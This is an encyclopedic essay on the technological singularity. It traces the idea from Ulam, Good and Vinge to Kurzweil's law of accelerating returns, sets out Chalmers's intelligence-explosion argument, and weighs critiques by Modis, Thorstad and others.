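# The technological singularity as a scenario for a transhuman and post-human society, and its critics

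## What people mean by the singularity

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology advances so fast that human affairs change in ways people cannot now predict or control. In most versions, artificial intelligence causes it. Once machines are better than people at inventing things, including better machines, human intelligence no longer limits the pace of progress. Many who expect such a period also expect people to merge with their machines and stop being biological, and some add that sex and gender will then become matters of choice. Sceptics have included the psychologist Steven Pinker and the chip-maker Gordon Moore, whose "law" of steadily improving hardware believers often cite.

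Three terms recur throughout the debate. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks, though no one has defined it exactly. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a study of how people predict AI's future, uses the term without a very precise definition to mean AI that equals or surpasses humans over a range of tasks. Superintelligence is an intellect far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field. Recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems over repeated generations, is the usual proposal for how AGI might become superintelligence.

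### Where the word comes from

Mathematicians use "singularity" for a point at which a quantity stops having a finite value. For example, 1/x grows without limit as a positive x shrinks towards zero, and has no value at zero. Physicists borrowed the word for the centre of a black hole, where, in Stephen Hawking's words, "our ability to predict the future would break down" (quoted in a Long Now Foundation article on Vinge). The event horizon is the boundary around the black hole, and no light from inside it can escape. Writers who applied the word to history borrowed both ideas, the quantity that grows without limit and the boundary nobody can see past, and have not always distinguished between them.

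The first known use of "singularity" for a point in human history is in *John von Neumann*, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend, the computing pioneer. In one sentence, Ulam recalled a conversation about "the ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. He was summarising the conversation and did not record which of them chose the term, though later writers often print the sentence as von Neumann's own words. He did not mention thinking machines. The idea itself is older. Fisher and Severini point to the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction to a general "Law of Acceleration" and later extended it to human thought.

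Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) places this remark near the start of a timeline of such ideas. In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good explained how this could happen. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, the machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, though writers who repeat the line often omit this condition.

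Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, connected the word "singularity" with intelligent machines. He first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, and in January 1983 he told readers of *Omni* magazine that greater-than-human intelligence would bring a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". The *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction* reprints the passage under *Singularity*, along with his complaint that an author setting a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between, to delay progress enough for the world to stay intelligible. In a 2001 interview he said that he and von Neumann both expected an unknowable future, but that for him the fundamental reason was that "technology creates something that is smarter than human".

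Vinge (1993) gave the full version in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a symposium that NASA sponsored. He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence and expected one of them to succeed within thirty years. The routes were computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, links between person and computer so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. At that point, he wrote, "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Speed alone would not be enough for this. He called a human-level mind running a million times faster than a brain only weakly superhuman, and asked whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of doggy living. Strong superhumanity would differ from us in kind, as we differ from the dog.

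In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1976) conceded that human-level performance in most areas looked as elusive as ever. But his 1988 book *Mind Children* described a "postbiological world dominated by self-improving, thinking machines", in which culture passes from one generation of machines to the next and no longer depends on human bodies.

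The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized these ideas in *The Singularity Is Near*. Its opening chapter, *The Six Epochs* (Kurzweil Library, 2005), defines the singularity as "a future period during which the pace of technological change will be so rapid", and its effects so deep, that human life changes irreversibly. Kurzweil bases this prediction on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the thesis that technological change speeds up exponentially because each advance helps produce the next. He dates the singularity to about 2045 and places it in a history of the whole universe. In his account, physics and chemistry give rise to life, life to brains, and brains to technology. Human and machine intelligence then merge, and the merged intelligence spreads through the cosmos.

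### Three claims under one name

Fisher and Severini cite a count of nine overlapping theories of the singularity. The most useful classification has only three, and it comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), who takes part in the debate. He complained that people kept mashing separate theses into "Singularity paste", and he gave each thesis a modest and a strong form.

He associates the thesis of accelerating change with Kurzweil. The modest version is that new technology speeds up the development of more technology, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change next. The strong version is that technological change follows smooth, usually exponential curves, which forecasters can use to predict with fair precision when AI will arrive.

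Vinge's event horizon thesis is that human brains have produced all progress so far, and minds better than ours would make a future stranger than most science fiction. In its strong form, the thesis holds that everything after such minds arrive is unpredictable, because nobody can know what a superhuman mind would do without being at least as clever. Similarly, nobody could predict the next move of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, without playing at its level.

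Yudkowsky credits the idea of an intelligence explosion to Good and himself. Intelligence produces technology, so technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version of the idea, each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. Intelligence then rises, though not necessarily smoothly, and reaches superintelligence before physical limits stop it.

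Yudkowsky argued that the modest forms support one another but the strong forms tend to contradict one another. In his chapter, for example, Kurzweil predicts that by 2100 the machine part of our minds will exceed the unaided human brain by a factor of trillions of trillions. If Vinge's strong claim is right, nobody can give a figure for a date so far past the horizon. If Yudkowsky's is right, the figure comes from the wrong curve, because minds running at transistor speed would progress faster than the trend set by human engineers. Good's explosion also contradicts Vinge's horizon, since "it will run up to superintelligence before it hits physical limits" is a forecast about what lies past that horizon.

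In response to the complaint about speed, Kurzweil agrees that machines will redesign themselves in ever faster cycles, and says his law predicts this. On his account, the handover to machines lets the acceleration continue after humans can no longer keep up. But this answer works only if the machines speed up progress by about as much as the old curve predicts, which would be a coincidence unless something explains it.

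Kurzweil and Vinge are closer on prediction than their strong claims suggest. Kurzweil finds it difficult, "although not impossible", to look past the horizon. Vinge calls what lies beyond it unknowable, but then describes minds that communicate at enormous bandwidth and copy and merge pieces of themselves. The chess comparison also proves less than it seems to, because a weak player who cannot name Deep Blue's next move can still say with some confidence who will win.

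Forethought's more recent *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes the types by what AI must improve. In the first, software improvements alone are enough. In the second, AI must also improve chip technology, and in the third, the "full-stack" version, it must improve chip production too. The type affects how fast the explosion would be, because training a new model takes less time than building a chip factory.

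### Transhuman and posthuman

Transhumanism is the movement that favours using technology to go beyond human biological limits. A transhuman is still recognisably human but has abilities that implants, drugs or genetic changes have pushed past the usual range. A posthuman, as transhumanists use the word, is a being so altered or artificial that it no longer counts as human. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) used it this way in a debate with Vinge, on the mailing list of an early transhumanist group, the Extropians, about whether humans could understand posthumans at all.

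People who expect the singularity disagree about the word "post-human". Vinge wrote of a "Post-Human era", but Kurzweil insists that future machines "will be human, even if they are not biological", because they will carry on a civilisation that humans began. Two people could agree on what machines will exist and still disagree about whether to call them human, depending on whether they define being human by biology or by descent.

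Humanities scholars use "posthuman" in a different sense. Critical posthumanism is a school that questions the idea of "the human", especially the Enlightenment picture of a self-contained, rational individual who stands above animals, machines and nature. Its scholars ask who created that picture and whom it excluded, including women and colonised peoples. For them, "posthuman" describes a way of thinking about people who already exist, so it doesn't depend on new technology. In *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles set the two senses against each other by attacking Moravec's idea that a mind could leave its body behind and lose nothing. Critics of this kind think transhumanism keeps the old humanist picture and adds better technology. So engineers who talk of the posthuman are usually making a forecast that humanities scholars using the same word may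 well be criticising.

### The singularitarians

In 1991 the Extropian writer Mark Plus coined "singularitarian" for anyone who believed in the concept of the singularity. The word soon came to mean a person who works to bring the singularity about and to make it go well. Yudkowsky wrote a statement of principles for the movement in 2000 and in the same year co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He at first wanted to hasten the singularity, but within months he began to worry that a very intelligent machine would not automatically be benevolent. The institute came to describe its work as making the consequences of an intelligence explosion good, and said it did not know exactly when one would occur. Kurzweil uses "singularitarian" more loosely, for anyone who understands the singularity and has reflected on what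 it means for his or her own life. In 2009 he helped to found Singularity University, a private institute that teaches executives and entrepreneurs about fast-moving technologies. The label has gone out of fashion, but Fisher and Severini find the same assumptions in later writers who avoid it, among them Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who announced in 2026 that the singularity had begun.

### Three shapes of growth

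Much of the disagreement between singularitarians and their critics is about what kind of curve technological progress follows. Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so its doubling time never changes. In Kurzweil's illustration, lily pads on a lake double every few days. They cover less than 1 percent of the water when the owner goes on holiday and all of it when he returns, because seven doublings multiply their number by 128. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time shrinks and the curve goes to infinity at a finite date. An S-curve, or logistic curve, looks exponential at first and then levels off at a limit. The three curves below start at 1 and double in the first ten years, and the S-curve has a ceiling of 10.

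| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.8 | 4 | 2.7 |
| 19 | 3.7 | 20 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 4 | no finite value | 3.6 |
| 40 | 16 | – | 7.4 |
| 60 | 64 | – | 9.4 |

Each hyperbolic value is 20 divided by the number of years left until year 20. The value doubles each time the remaining time halves, so successive doublings take 10 years, then 5, then 2.5, and infinitely many fit into two decades. Only this curve has a mathematical singularity, and no real quantity could follow it all the way to year 20. Kurzweil explains the word "singularity" with a function of the same kind, 1/x, but the growth he predicts is exponential, or sometimes "double" exponential, meaning that the growth rate itself grows exponentially. He acknowledges that neither reaches infinity at any date, and he uses "singularity" to mean the part of the curve that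 is steep enough to look vertical to an unenhanced human.

Telling an exponential from an S-curve is harder. At year 15 the values are 2.8 and 2.7, a difference that noise would hide in most real measurements, but by year 60 they are 64 and 9.4. An old Extropian FAQ defined the singularity as the inflection point of an S-curve, where technology advances fastest and is about to slow down. On the S-curve above, that point falls at about year 27. Yudkowsky objected that this definition came with no argument. It would also be an odd singularity, because people could recognise it only once progress had begun to slow.

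## The argument from accelerating technology

Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but his law of accelerating returns holds that technology as a whole will keep growing exponentially because people switch to a new approach when the old one reaches its limit. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he takes the law as proof that the singularity is "not just likely but inevitable". His forecast therefore depends on whether the trend is real and will last.

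### The law step by step

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) expresses the feedback behind the law as a simple model of computing. V is the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Power is proportional to knowledge, so V = aW. Knowledge grows at a rate proportional to power, so dW/dt = bV. Together these give dW/dt = abW, so knowledge grows exponentially.

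He then adds money. Useful computers attract investment, and if spending N also grows exponentially, knowledge grows as dW/dt = abNW. The growth rate is now abN, which itself rises exponentially. This is the "double" exponential that he sees in the data. (The solution he prints contains a slip, and as written its growth rate rises only in a straight line, but his assumptions do lead to a double exponential.)

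Kurzweil plots the price-performance of 49 calculating machines from across the twentieth century, meaning the calculations per second that $1,000 buys after adjusting for inflation. He estimates that it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. The machines use five basic technical approaches, which he calls "paradigms": electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, covers only the last of these. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to take over.

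In his own history of computing costs, published in 2007, the economist William Nordhaus confirmed that performance had improved more than a trillionfold since people calculated by hand, but he found a sharp break around the Second World War where Kurzweil sees one smoothly steepening curve. Progress since 2001 is a better test. Kurzweil's formula gives about 2.5 billion calculations per second for $1,000 in 2000, and he expected the same money to buy 20 million billion, his estimate for a human brain, around 2023. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card, released in late 2022, cost $1,599, or a little over $900 in 2000 dollars. It performs about 83 trillion ordinary calculations per second, or about 660 trillion of the low-precision kind that AI uses. That is 30 to 240 times less than Kurzweil predicted, and it implies a doubling every 15 to 18 months since 2000. Exponential growth therefore continued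 through a change of approach, from general-purpose processors to graphics chips that do thousands of calculations in parallel. But the "double" exponential requires the doubling time to keep shrinking, and it did not.

### From computers to biology and nanotechnology

Kurzweil thinks the law of accelerating returns covers every information technology, and he expects it to extend to matter itself. His best example is the human genome. Kurzweil (2005) writes in *The Singularity Is Near* that biochemists in 1990 had just spent a year sequencing one ten-thousandth of it and doubted that anyone could finish within fifteen years. But if output doubles each year from that start, the sequencing is complete in the fourteenth year, and the project did finish slightly early.

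The cost of reading a genome kept falling, from about $100 million in 2001 to under $1,000 by the early 2020s, but medicine did not speed up to match. Jack Scannell and colleagues found in 2012 that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950. At a 2003 conference, James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, predicted that within fifty years drugs would let people eat freely without gaining weight. Kurzweil replied that it would take five to ten. US regulators approved semaglutide for weight loss in 2021, eighteen years later, but it works largely by reducing appetite.

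Kurzweil's predictions about nanotechnology have fared worse. He observed in 2001 that the key parts of many technologies were shrinking by a factor of about 5.6 in each dimension per decade. From trends like this he predicted devices in the 2020s that could make almost any physical product from cheap raw materials, but no such device exists. Trends can also stop. *Review of Kurzweil The Singularity Is Near*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of top speeds in aerospace, which rose exponentially until people reached space and then levelled off.

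### The chart that points to now

The most famous chart in Kurzweil's book, "Countdown to Singularity", plots major events, from the origin of life to the personal computer, by how long ago each one happened and how long passed before the next. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step along an axis multiplies the number of years by ten, and the points fall close to a straight line. Kurzweil sees one continuous acceleration, with technology taking over from biological evolution.

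Ray Kurzweil estimates that the rate of technological "paradigm shifts" now doubles every decade, and concludes that the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. Applying each decade's final rate to the whole decade gives roughly that figure: ten years at twice the rate of 2000, ten at four times, and so on up to 1,024 times, for a total of 20,460. If the rate rises smoothly instead, the total is about 14,800. A bigger problem is that nobody has defined a year of progress, so neither figure can be checked.

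Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, attacked Kurzweil's chart in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a 2006 post on his blog The Technium. Kurzweil's line stops some decades before the present. If it is extended to the edge of the chart, the gap between events shrinks to nothing today, whatever today's date is. Kelly suggested that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the same chart in 1800, he would have found a singularity that year.

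The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis supplied some of Kurzweil's data, so this can be tested. The dates below come from the list of 28 milestones reprinted in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024).

| Milestone | Years to the next one | Years before 2000 | Years before 1800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel, writing | 2,470 | 4,907 | 4,707 |
| Democracy, city-states | 997 | 2,437 | 2,237 |
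| Zero and decimals | 901 | 1,440 | 1,240 |
| Renaissance | 316 | 539 | 339 |

Kelly is right that, measured from either date, the gaps shrink toward zero at the moment when someone draws the chart. But this gives the chart the wrong shape for Kurzweil's purposes. He predicts exponential growth, and gaps that are always the same fraction of the time remaining mean hyperbolic growth.

The chart still gives some information, because evenly spaced events would have produced a flat line. The listed events crowd together towards the present, but this could result from how people compile such lists. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked whether Kurzweil was choosing points to fit the curves he wanted. Kurzweil answered in *One Half an Argument*, on Edge, that more data only made the trends clearer, and asked whether Lanier could imagine a calculator from 1901 with better price-performance than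 a machine from 2001. That is a good answer for computers, whose speed and price anyone can measure, but it doesn't help with milestones, which have no unit of measurement.

Kurzweil defends his choice of milestones by saying that he combined fifteen lists, from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same acceleration in all of them. This rules out the suspicion that he picked the events himself. But two of the fifteen lists are Modis's own, and everyone who compiled one was looking back from roughly the same date. In 2012 Modis suggested that milestones may only seem to crowd toward the present because people remember recent events better than distant ones. An acquaintance had told him that Facebook belonged on his list because it was as important as the internet, and he wondered whether anyone would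 think so in a thousand years. He has since argued that the most important milestones are likely to be remembered anyway.

### Knees and ceilings

Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that technology was reaching the "knee of the curve", the stage at which exponential growth becomes noticeable and, soon afterwards, explosive. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, points out that an exponential has no knee. On a logarithmic scale it is a straight line, and on an ordinary scale the apparent bend moves when the axis changes. A plot of ten doublings appears to bend around the seventh, and a plot of twenty around the seventeenth. Kurzweil has since accepted the mathematical point, but replies that doubling 100 million internet nodes affects people more than doubling a thousand did. That is true, but it means the knee marks when people notice a technology rather than a change in the curve.

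Modis mainly argues that natural growth always has a ceiling. In the logistic equation, dX/dt = αX(1 − X/M), growth depends on the amount X already achieved and the room left below the ceiling M. By the time X reaches 13 percent of the ceiling, the exponential that the curve first resembled is 15 percent above it, and Modis takes this as the point where people can tell the two apart. If Kurzweil's "knee" comes at about that stage, only a sevenfold increase remains. From historical cases such as American oil production, Modis raises this to at most fourteenfold, which is still far too little for a singularity.

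Kurzweil replies that new paradigms start new S-curves, and that together these curves continue the exponential growth. Modis answers that a chain of S-curves is part of a larger S-curve, which will also level off. His own example shows how hard the larger curve's limit is to find. He treated US oil production as nearing its limit, but hydraulic fracturing then raised annual production above its 1970 peak.

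Modis's other forecasts from 2012 have been no more accurate. He estimated that microchips had reached about an eighth of their maximum transistor count, but Apple's M3 Max of 2023 has 92 billion transistors, about thirty times as many as the 3.1 billion in Intel's Poulson processor of 2012. He wrote that American internet use had reached its ceiling at 72 percent of the population, and it is now above 90 percent. He expected US economic growth to slow progressively from 2013 because an S-curve fitted output about three times better than an exponential did, by a standard measure of error. Growth instead averaged about 2.4 percent a year over the next decade, up from 1.8 percent in the decade before. Modis set his ceilings too low, although Kurzweil's curve for computing also proved wrong, in his case by running too high. Even a close fit to the early part of an S-curve is a poor guide to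 where the curve will level off.

### Were the milestones late?

Modis also tested the acceleration by predicting when the next milestones would occur. He assumed that all major milestones are equally important, and that a milestone's importance is the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next, so a shorter gap means a larger jump in complexity. An exponential and an S-curve fitted his data about equally well except at the most recent point. The exponential predicted new milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, while the S-curve predicted one in 2033 and another in 2078. While preparing a talk for a symposium in Prague in September 2021, Modis concluded that none of the exponential's five milestones had appeared, and that nothing since the 1990s compared with the internet, DNA or nuclear energy.

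ChatGPT came out fourteen months later. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) now counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone on a par with the internet. He had forecast a milestone for 2033, 38 years after the previous one, and had named AI as a candidate, so it arrived ten years early. After refitting his curve, he expects the next milestone around 2050 to 2052, instead of the 2078 predicted by the old curve.

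The exponential schedule still looks wrong, since it required five milestones by 2021 and Modis counts one by 2023. But the 2021 claim that change had passed its peak now looks wrong too. Events since then also make milestones harder to count. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI-generated proof, announced in September 2026, that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time under a smooth external force. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an internal model. Modis's method has no rule for deciding whether these results belong to the 2023 milestone or start another. One of the four lists he used to get his new dates came from ChatGPT, though he checked and edited it.

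### From faster computers to faster progress

In *MIT Technology Review* in 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves largely accepted the hardware trend. They objected that human-level AI also needs software, and that writing it would require a deep scientific understanding of the mind. They expected a "complexity brake" to slow progress in that understanding even as computers get faster, because the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to go further.

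Kurzweil replied the same month that the brain's design must be simpler than it looks. The human genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, and he attributed about half of that to the brain, which builds its detail by repeating a few patterns. He also argued that software improves quickly. On one benchmark problem, better algorithms had brought a 43,000-fold speed-up over fifteen years, compared with about a thousandfold from faster processors. The genome argument is weak, because short instructions for growing a brain need not make the brain easy to understand. Neuroscientists still have no full account of human thought, so Allen and Greaves were right that complexity slows progress in understanding it. But this did not hold AI back as they expected, because today's systems learned from enormous amounts of text and other data, and their builders did not first have to understand the brain.

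Hardware progress also appears to have become harder to sustain. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that doubling the density of chips took more than eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In Kurzweil's model, extra spending makes the growth rate rise, but the semiconductor industry needed extra spending to keep the rate from falling.

Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research centre, argued in 2005 that innovation had been slowing for more than a century. He took over 7,000 important innovations from a history of science and technology, divided them by world population, and found that the rate peaked in 1873. He also found that US patents per head peaked in 1915. However, historians may not yet have recognised recent innovations, and dividing by world population makes the rate fall whenever population grows in places where few people have the means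 to do research. Patenting has also since passed its 1915 peak. The US granted about 43,000 patents that year, or 430 per million people, while in 2019 American residents alone received about 167,000, or 510 per million. Patent counts also depend on the law and on company strategy, so the recovery is not strong evidence of acceleration.

Economic statistics are a harder objection to dismiss. Robert Gordon, in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), tracked US total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. It grew by about 1.9 percent a year from 1920 to 1970, the decades in which electricity, cars and indoor plumbing spread, and by about 0.6 percent a year from 1970 to 1994. Computers and the internet raised the rate to about 1 percent for a decade, and then it fell to 0.4 percent. In a post on Kurzweil's ideas, Econlib (2005) proposed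 testing whether output per person in 2025 was more than five times its 2005 level, which it said would make worries about debt and pensions trivial. US output per person rose by less than a third over that period.

Nordhaus explained how computing could improve so fast while the economy did not. If firms can replace workers and other inputs with computing, computing's share of the economy rises and raises overall growth. If they need both together, cheaper computing shrinks its share of spending, and the slowest-improving parts of the economy limit overall growth. In a paper first circulated in 2015, he looked for signs that the economy was approaching the first situation. Most of his tests were negative, and projecting the positive ones forward put the acceleration many decades away. His data and Gordon's are strong evidence against Kurzweil's claim that the pace of progress in general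 was already doubling every decade. They are much weaker evidence against a later acceleration that AI might cause, because they end before AI could do much research.

### A date with infinity

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot forecast in the journal *Science* that the human population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Fisher and Severini report a similar forecast by Henry Adams, who expected technological progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

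The three engineers reasoned that most animals compete with one another as their numbers grow, but people communicate and cooperate. A larger population could therefore be better at overcoming nature, and the growth rate would rise with the number of people. This assumption leads to a hyperbola. They fitted one to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and got

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

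where N is the population and t is the year. The typical error was about 7 percent. *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution* calls the fit extremely accurate.

The formula gives a population of 2.79 billion for the start of 1960, when 66.87 years remained (179 billion divided by 66.87^0.99, which is about 64.1). The real population was about 3.0 billion. For the start of 2020, when 6.87 years remained, the formula gives 26.6 billion, but the real population was about 7.8 billion.

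| Start of year | Formula (billions) | Real population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

For more than thirty years the forecast looked good. Stuart Umpleby titled a 1987 article "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, judged population to be ahead even in 1994, halfway to the date. But world population growth had peaked at a little over 2 percent a year in the 1960s and then declined, while under the formula it should have kept rising, to 2.5 percent in 1987 and 14 percent in 2020. Population had built up such a lead over the forecast by the mid-1970s that the slowdown stayed hidden for another two decades.

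*End of the world in 2026?* blames the failure on the lack of any resource limit in the model. A limit would have stopped the curve from reaching infinity, but growth slowed because birth rates fell while most people were becoming richer and better fed, not because of scarcity. Women had about five children each in the 1960s and about 2.3 by 2020, as more girls went to school, contraception spread and more children survived. For most of history, better technology had meant more surviving people, who then produced more technology. That feedback stopped once families used their gains to raise fewer children. The 1960 paper had called for families of just over two children, but said this would require a deliberate system of control.

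"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" predicted that world population would approach infinity on that date, with a margin of error of five and a half years. The day passed with about 8.3 billion people alive. The margin covered only the scatter of the data around the curve and made no allowance for people changing how they lived. The failed prediction does not refute Kurzweil, whose exponential never reaches infinity. But his chart of milestones has the same hyperbolic shape as the population curve, which failed despite having a clearer unit, a stated mechanism and two thousand years of data.

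## The argument that machines will design better machines

The argument for an intelligence explosion supposes that people build a machine better than themselves at designing machines. In Good's version, this ultraintelligent machine designs a better one, which designs a better one still, and so on. Unlike Kurzweil's forecast, the argument does not depend on a trend continuing.

Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He expected the first one to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. He declined to guess how its successors would work, since ultraintelligent machines would design them.

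In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) answered the objection that a machine could design better than people do and still be unable to design anything better than itself. If people designed the first such machine, it is no better than the best machine people can design, so a machine that can improve on the best human design can also improve on itself. But the improvements could still shrink with each generation and add up to very little, and Chalmers reformulated the argument to make this problem explicit.

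### From human level to far beyond it

Chalmers's version has three premises and a conclusion:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. If there is AI of that kind, there will soon be superintelligence, meaning AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.
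4. So there will be superintelligence.

David Chalmers allows centuries for human-level AI to arrive and decades for each later step. Every line of his argument also carries the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop developing AI.

Chalmers argues that human-level AI can be built because the brain is a machine, which engineers could eventually copy closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it faster. In a 2012 reply to 26 commentaries, he gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role, partly because intelligence may have evolved on Earth by extraordinary luck. Both arguments matter less now, because machine learning has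 produced systems that match people on a wide range of tasks.

Whether human-level AI leads to AI more intelligent than any human depends on the method people use to build human-level AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary human reproduction is not extendible, and neither is copying brains, since a more exact copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original. But he expected machine learning to be extendible, and people have since extended it many times with more data, more computing power and better algorithms.

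The step to superintelligence depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose that superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence, and that the first machine past human level is 10 percent better than its makers. If every later generation is also 10 percent better than the one before, the 49th is superintelligent. But if the gain halves each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5, no generation is ever more than about 21 percent above human level. In this example, the thesis therefore has to hold for about fifty generations, but not forever.

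Chalmers's main evidence is a comparison between Alan Turing and an average person. He argues that a fairly small advantage in design ability allowed Turing to design a computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance. The philosopher David Thorstad replies in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that one case from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, is weak evidence about the fiftieth generation of machines. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer. Both points are right, and they leave the thesis with little direct support.

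A teacher at one of Chalmers's talks parodied the argument by suggesting that if people could train a "superteacher" who surpassed every existing teacher, the superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this, presumably because pupils' brains limit what any teacher can achieve. Machines might escape that limit, since their designers can change the "brain" itself, but someone still has to show that the gains would not shrink. Chalmers wrote in 2012 that the success of his arguments may depend largely on this question, and he was disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it.

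### Why the step past human level might be fast

Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom expected a much faster change than Chalmers's argument requires. In 1998 Yudkowsky coined the term "seed AI" for a first system with general problem-solving ability slightly above the human level, which would start designing better AIs. Chalmers notes that the starting system could in principle be well below human level, as long as it could improve itself. By 2017 Yudkowsky preferred to talk about "capability gain", meaning how a system's power grows with more resources and further improvement, and he treated self-improvement as only one part of it.

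In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defined a "fast" takeoff as one lasting minutes, hours or days, and a "moderate" one as lasting months or years. According to Thorstad, Bostrom thought one of the two highly likely. In Bostrom's model, the speed at which a system's intelligence grows equals "optimization power", the amount of skilled design effort applied to it, divided by "recalcitrance", its resistance to improvement. Once the system does most of the design work itself, each improvement also adds to the effort behind the next one.

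Bostrom gave several reasons why AI might be easy to improve near human level. A system could gain a great deal from more hardware or from reading more than any person could. If the first human-level AI were a copied brain, engineers could quickly simplify it to run faster. A single software insight might also turn a weak system into a very strong one, or a system might become general enough to start improving itself.

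Thorstad accepts that more hardware, more reading and faster copied brains would help, but sees no reason to think they would produce superintelligence. He regards the missing insight and the sudden turn to self-improvement as restatements of what Bostrom needs to prove. Language models have since provided a partial test of the reading example. They gained broad abilities from enormous amounts of text, but this took years and ever larger data centres.

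Bostrom also argued from history that if computing power doubled every eighteen months with constant effort, resistance must have fallen as systems improved, and that a continued fall would give hyperbolic growth. But Bloom and colleagues found that chip-makers needed ever more researchers to keep Moore's law going, so effort was not constant. The evidence doesn't support Bostrom's assumption of falling resistance, though a fast takeoff could still happen if machines supplied enough extra effort.

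### Diminishing returns, bottlenecks and physical limits

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. He doubts that they would then keep improving fast enough, for long enough, to become hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people. He considers the claim that they would extraordinary, and thinks its defenders therefore need extraordinary evidence.

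His first specific objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it, where the easy fish go first. Rich countries spent over 60 percent more on agricultural research in 1991 than in 1971, after inflation, but growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. He argues that replacing human researchers with machines would not help, because the difficulty lies in the problem and not in the researchers.

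Progress slows as ideas get harder to find if the amount of research is fixed, but an intelligence explosion would increase that amount. Chips kept improving for decades because companies hired more people to work on them, and better AI could supply more researchers much faster than universities do. Diminishing returns would slow the explosion, but would stop it only if ideas became harder to find faster than the machines' research effort grew.

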